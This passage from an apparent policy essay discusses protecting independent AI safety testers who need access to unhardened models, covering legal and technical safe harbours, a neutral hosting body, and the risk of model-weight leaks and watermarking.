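A company could also punish researchers who embarrass it. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its site. Facebook said their data collection method broke its rules and that it had to protect users' privacy. The researchers said the company was trying to silence them. A safety tester who depends on a developer for an unhardened model could lose access in the same way, and the developer may also be able to see her results before she publishes them.

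In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for independent research on AI systems. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who did good-faith research and reported problems responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect the same people from losing their accounts, either by letting a trusted outside body approve researchers or by offering an independent appeal to those whose accounts were closed. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

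Technical protection, which keeps researchers' accounts open, matters more for vetted access than legal protection. Neither the section 1201 exemption for security research nor a promise not to sue stops a company from closing an account. A useful agreement would let the developer suspend a researcher at once in an emergency, but require it to give reasons and accept an outside reviewer's decision. It would also have to override terms like the one in OpenAI's biology programme that makes customers pay for claims arising from improper use of their access. A small university might refuse to accept such a term.

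Even with both safe harbours, a developer could refuse a critic access. If the developer gave its unhardened model to a public host such as NDIF, the host could choose the researchers and keep their work confidential until publication. Critics would then need approval from the host rather than the developer.

### If the unhardened copy leaks

When Meta announced the first LLaMA models in February 2023, it approved researchers case by case and made them accept a licence before giving them the weights. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download, and Meta had no way to recall the files.

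The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of copies. If each approved group has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18% with 20 groups and 87% with 200. Project Glasswing has about 200 organisations, though they use a hosted model and don't hold its weights.

A developer could mark each copy of a model to trace a leak to its source. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks built into the weights that can identify a single copy, but it is still difficult to make them both hard to notice and hard to remove. A watermark might make recipients more careful, but it would do nothing about a copy already public.

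Keeping one copy on a secure server avoids most of this risk, although somebody could still break into the server or bribe an employee. The developer already takes that risk with its own unhardened copy. Adding one well-protected public host would increase it far less than sending the weights to 200 laboratories would.
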